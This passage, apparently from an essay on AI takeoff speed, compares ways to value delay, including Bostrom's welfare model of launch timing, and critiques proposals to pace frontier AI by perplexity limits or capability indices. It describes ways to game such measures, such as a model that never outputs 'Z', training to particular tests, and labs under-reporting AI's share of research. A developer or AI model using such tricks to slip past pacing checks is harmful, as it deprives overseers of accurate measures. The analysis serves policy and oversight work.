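One could measure both effects by how much they change the probability of a catastrophe instead of in years. Most people in this debate care about time mainly because they think more of it lowers that probability. This scale can also handle every case above, since a burst of growth, a law that passes too late and a dangerous week after AGI can each be measured by how much risk they add.

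Putting both effects on one scale is especially useful where a small change in time has a large effect. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. If the first country wins, the risk of extinction is 50%. If its rival wins, the risk is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Each country has good reason to rush if it expects the other to rush, but may prefer to go slowly if the other goes slowly. If a few extra months of takeoff let them agree not to rush, the risk would fall by at least 40 percentage points.

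Weighted years approximate this scale. If an extra year before takeoff lowers the risk by one percentage point and an extra year during takeoff lowers it by three, *v* is 3. The approximation is good for small changes and poor near a threshold.

Nobody can observe these probabilities, and there are no past takeoffs from which to estimate them. A person who has no good estimate of *v* is also unlikely to have a good estimate of how many points a year of takeoff is worth. Finally, one developer's extra scaling would change the total by far less than people's estimates of it differ.

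Lowering the risk from AI as far as possible may not be the right goal. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes as surprising how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and notes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Bostrom summarizes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background risk from other disasters. If those disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than a thousandth of its current value.

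### Welfare with discounting

Economists would usually put risks, delays and benefits into one sum, and count benefits for less the later they come. Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence does this with years of life. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence largely ended aging and disease. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

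(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom then adds safety progress, the quality of life before and after AGI, aversion to risk and a discount rate, typically 3% a year. The big advantage of such a scale is that it includes what people lose by waiting. The break-even formula counts an earlier AGI only as a loss, but someone with a fatal illness might see it as the main benefit.

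One version of the model seems at first to support early scaling. In it, safety progress is moderate until AGI exists, very rapid for some weeks or months afterwards because researchers can study the real system, and still fast for about another year before it slows. If the decision-maker can choose both when AGI arrives and how long to pause before deploying it, the best plan is often to hurry towards AGI. In one example where AGI would arrive after five years by default, the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start.

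But the valuable time in this model is a deliberate pause after AGI. The time that early scaling adds to takeoff comes before AGI, when Bostrom assumes that safety progress is no faster than it is today, so *v* is 1 for safety research. Early scaling could still do well on this scale, but mostly because it brings AGI sooner, which others count as a drawback.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that the world might become more dangerous as AI approaches human level, for example because specialized systems help people make biological weapons. In the model, a higher death rate at that point shortens the best pause. Time at the highest capability levels therefore gets a lower weight than it otherwise would, because each month there allows more research but also more accidents and attacks.

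Another version includes safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best policy is then to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Part of the value of time here comes from what people learn from the tests, but only if they act on it. A fixed *v* can't capture that, because the value of another month depends on the latest test result.

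A welfare scale also requires ethical choices that people disagree about at least as much as they do about takeoff. One is the discount rate. In Bostrom's model, a higher rate favors a later launch if AGI only makes life longer, but can favor an earlier one if AGI also makes life much better. Another is whose welfare counts. The model includes only people alive today, but Bostrom's 2003 work showed that when future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

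Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic argued that society obviously shouldn't base its decisions on the interests of existing people. Bostrom replied that governments and voters usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. But he also wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He had originally planned a second analysis that minimized existential risk, but set it aside because of length.

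### What a capability axis would need

Weighting time by level requires a way to tell which level AI has reached. For a weighted sum, the axis only has to put systems in the right order, because stretching part of it doesn't change any system's weight or the years spent with that system. Peak growth and the square-root measure, which depends on the time spent per unit, also require equal distances along the axis to mean equal gains in capability. Any axis should also cover every source of progress, apply to all developers and be hard to manipulate.

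OpenAI proposed an axis in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training, known as pretraining. Its logarithm is the model's average surprise at each token, a word or piece of a word:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × sum of log(probability the model gave to each of the *N* actual tokens)

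On OpenAI's test data, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. This would suit a case where extra time is useless below some threshold, because developers would stay at each level until the necessary work was done.

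Perplexity has some advantages as an axis. It doesn't depend on how much of the research AI has done, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers their surprise per token. Suppose two models have the same total surprise on a passage, 120 units. The one that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 1.2 per token, and the one that splits it into 150 scores 0.8. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

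The larger problem is that perplexity misses gains from later stages of training and from reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares OpenAI's data points and finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Those gains account for nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, so a scale based on perplexity would show almost none of it.

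Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a similar point in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that a limit on perplexity would ignore reinforcement learning, be easy to manipulate and push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Kaplan compared perplexity with an index of capability:

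| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same perplexity but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has better perplexity than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. If the index is right, perplexity ranks these models in the wrong order, so it fails the weaker of the two requirements.

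Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. With perplexity held fixed, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved overall. On this estimate, a year at a fixed limit would contain about six months of normal progress, with a plausible range of four to nine months. The leading closed models might differ, particularly if a limit made their developers put everything into later training.

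The proposal would also create its own overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use. If a company broke the limit, or governments relaxed it, capabilities could quickly catch up to near the old trend. They argue that such an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first, which is the same break-even condition as for a pause. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on algorithmic research.

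They also show how easy it would be to cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and they could find it hard to tell an unusual but honest training method from cheating.

A broader index avoids some of these problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale without assuming how capability changes over time or with compute. The tests are run on finished models, so the index includes gains from reinforcement learning. But the distances between models depend partly on the statistical curve used to convert test scores into capability estimates, so the index is better for ordering models than for measuring peak growth. Developers can also train for particular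 tests.

The share of AI research that AI does might be a better axis for takeoff than general ability, because it is closer to what makes progress accelerate. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this share for Anthropic's own work, along with how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures, which matters because a company that wants to keep scaling has a reason to report a low share.
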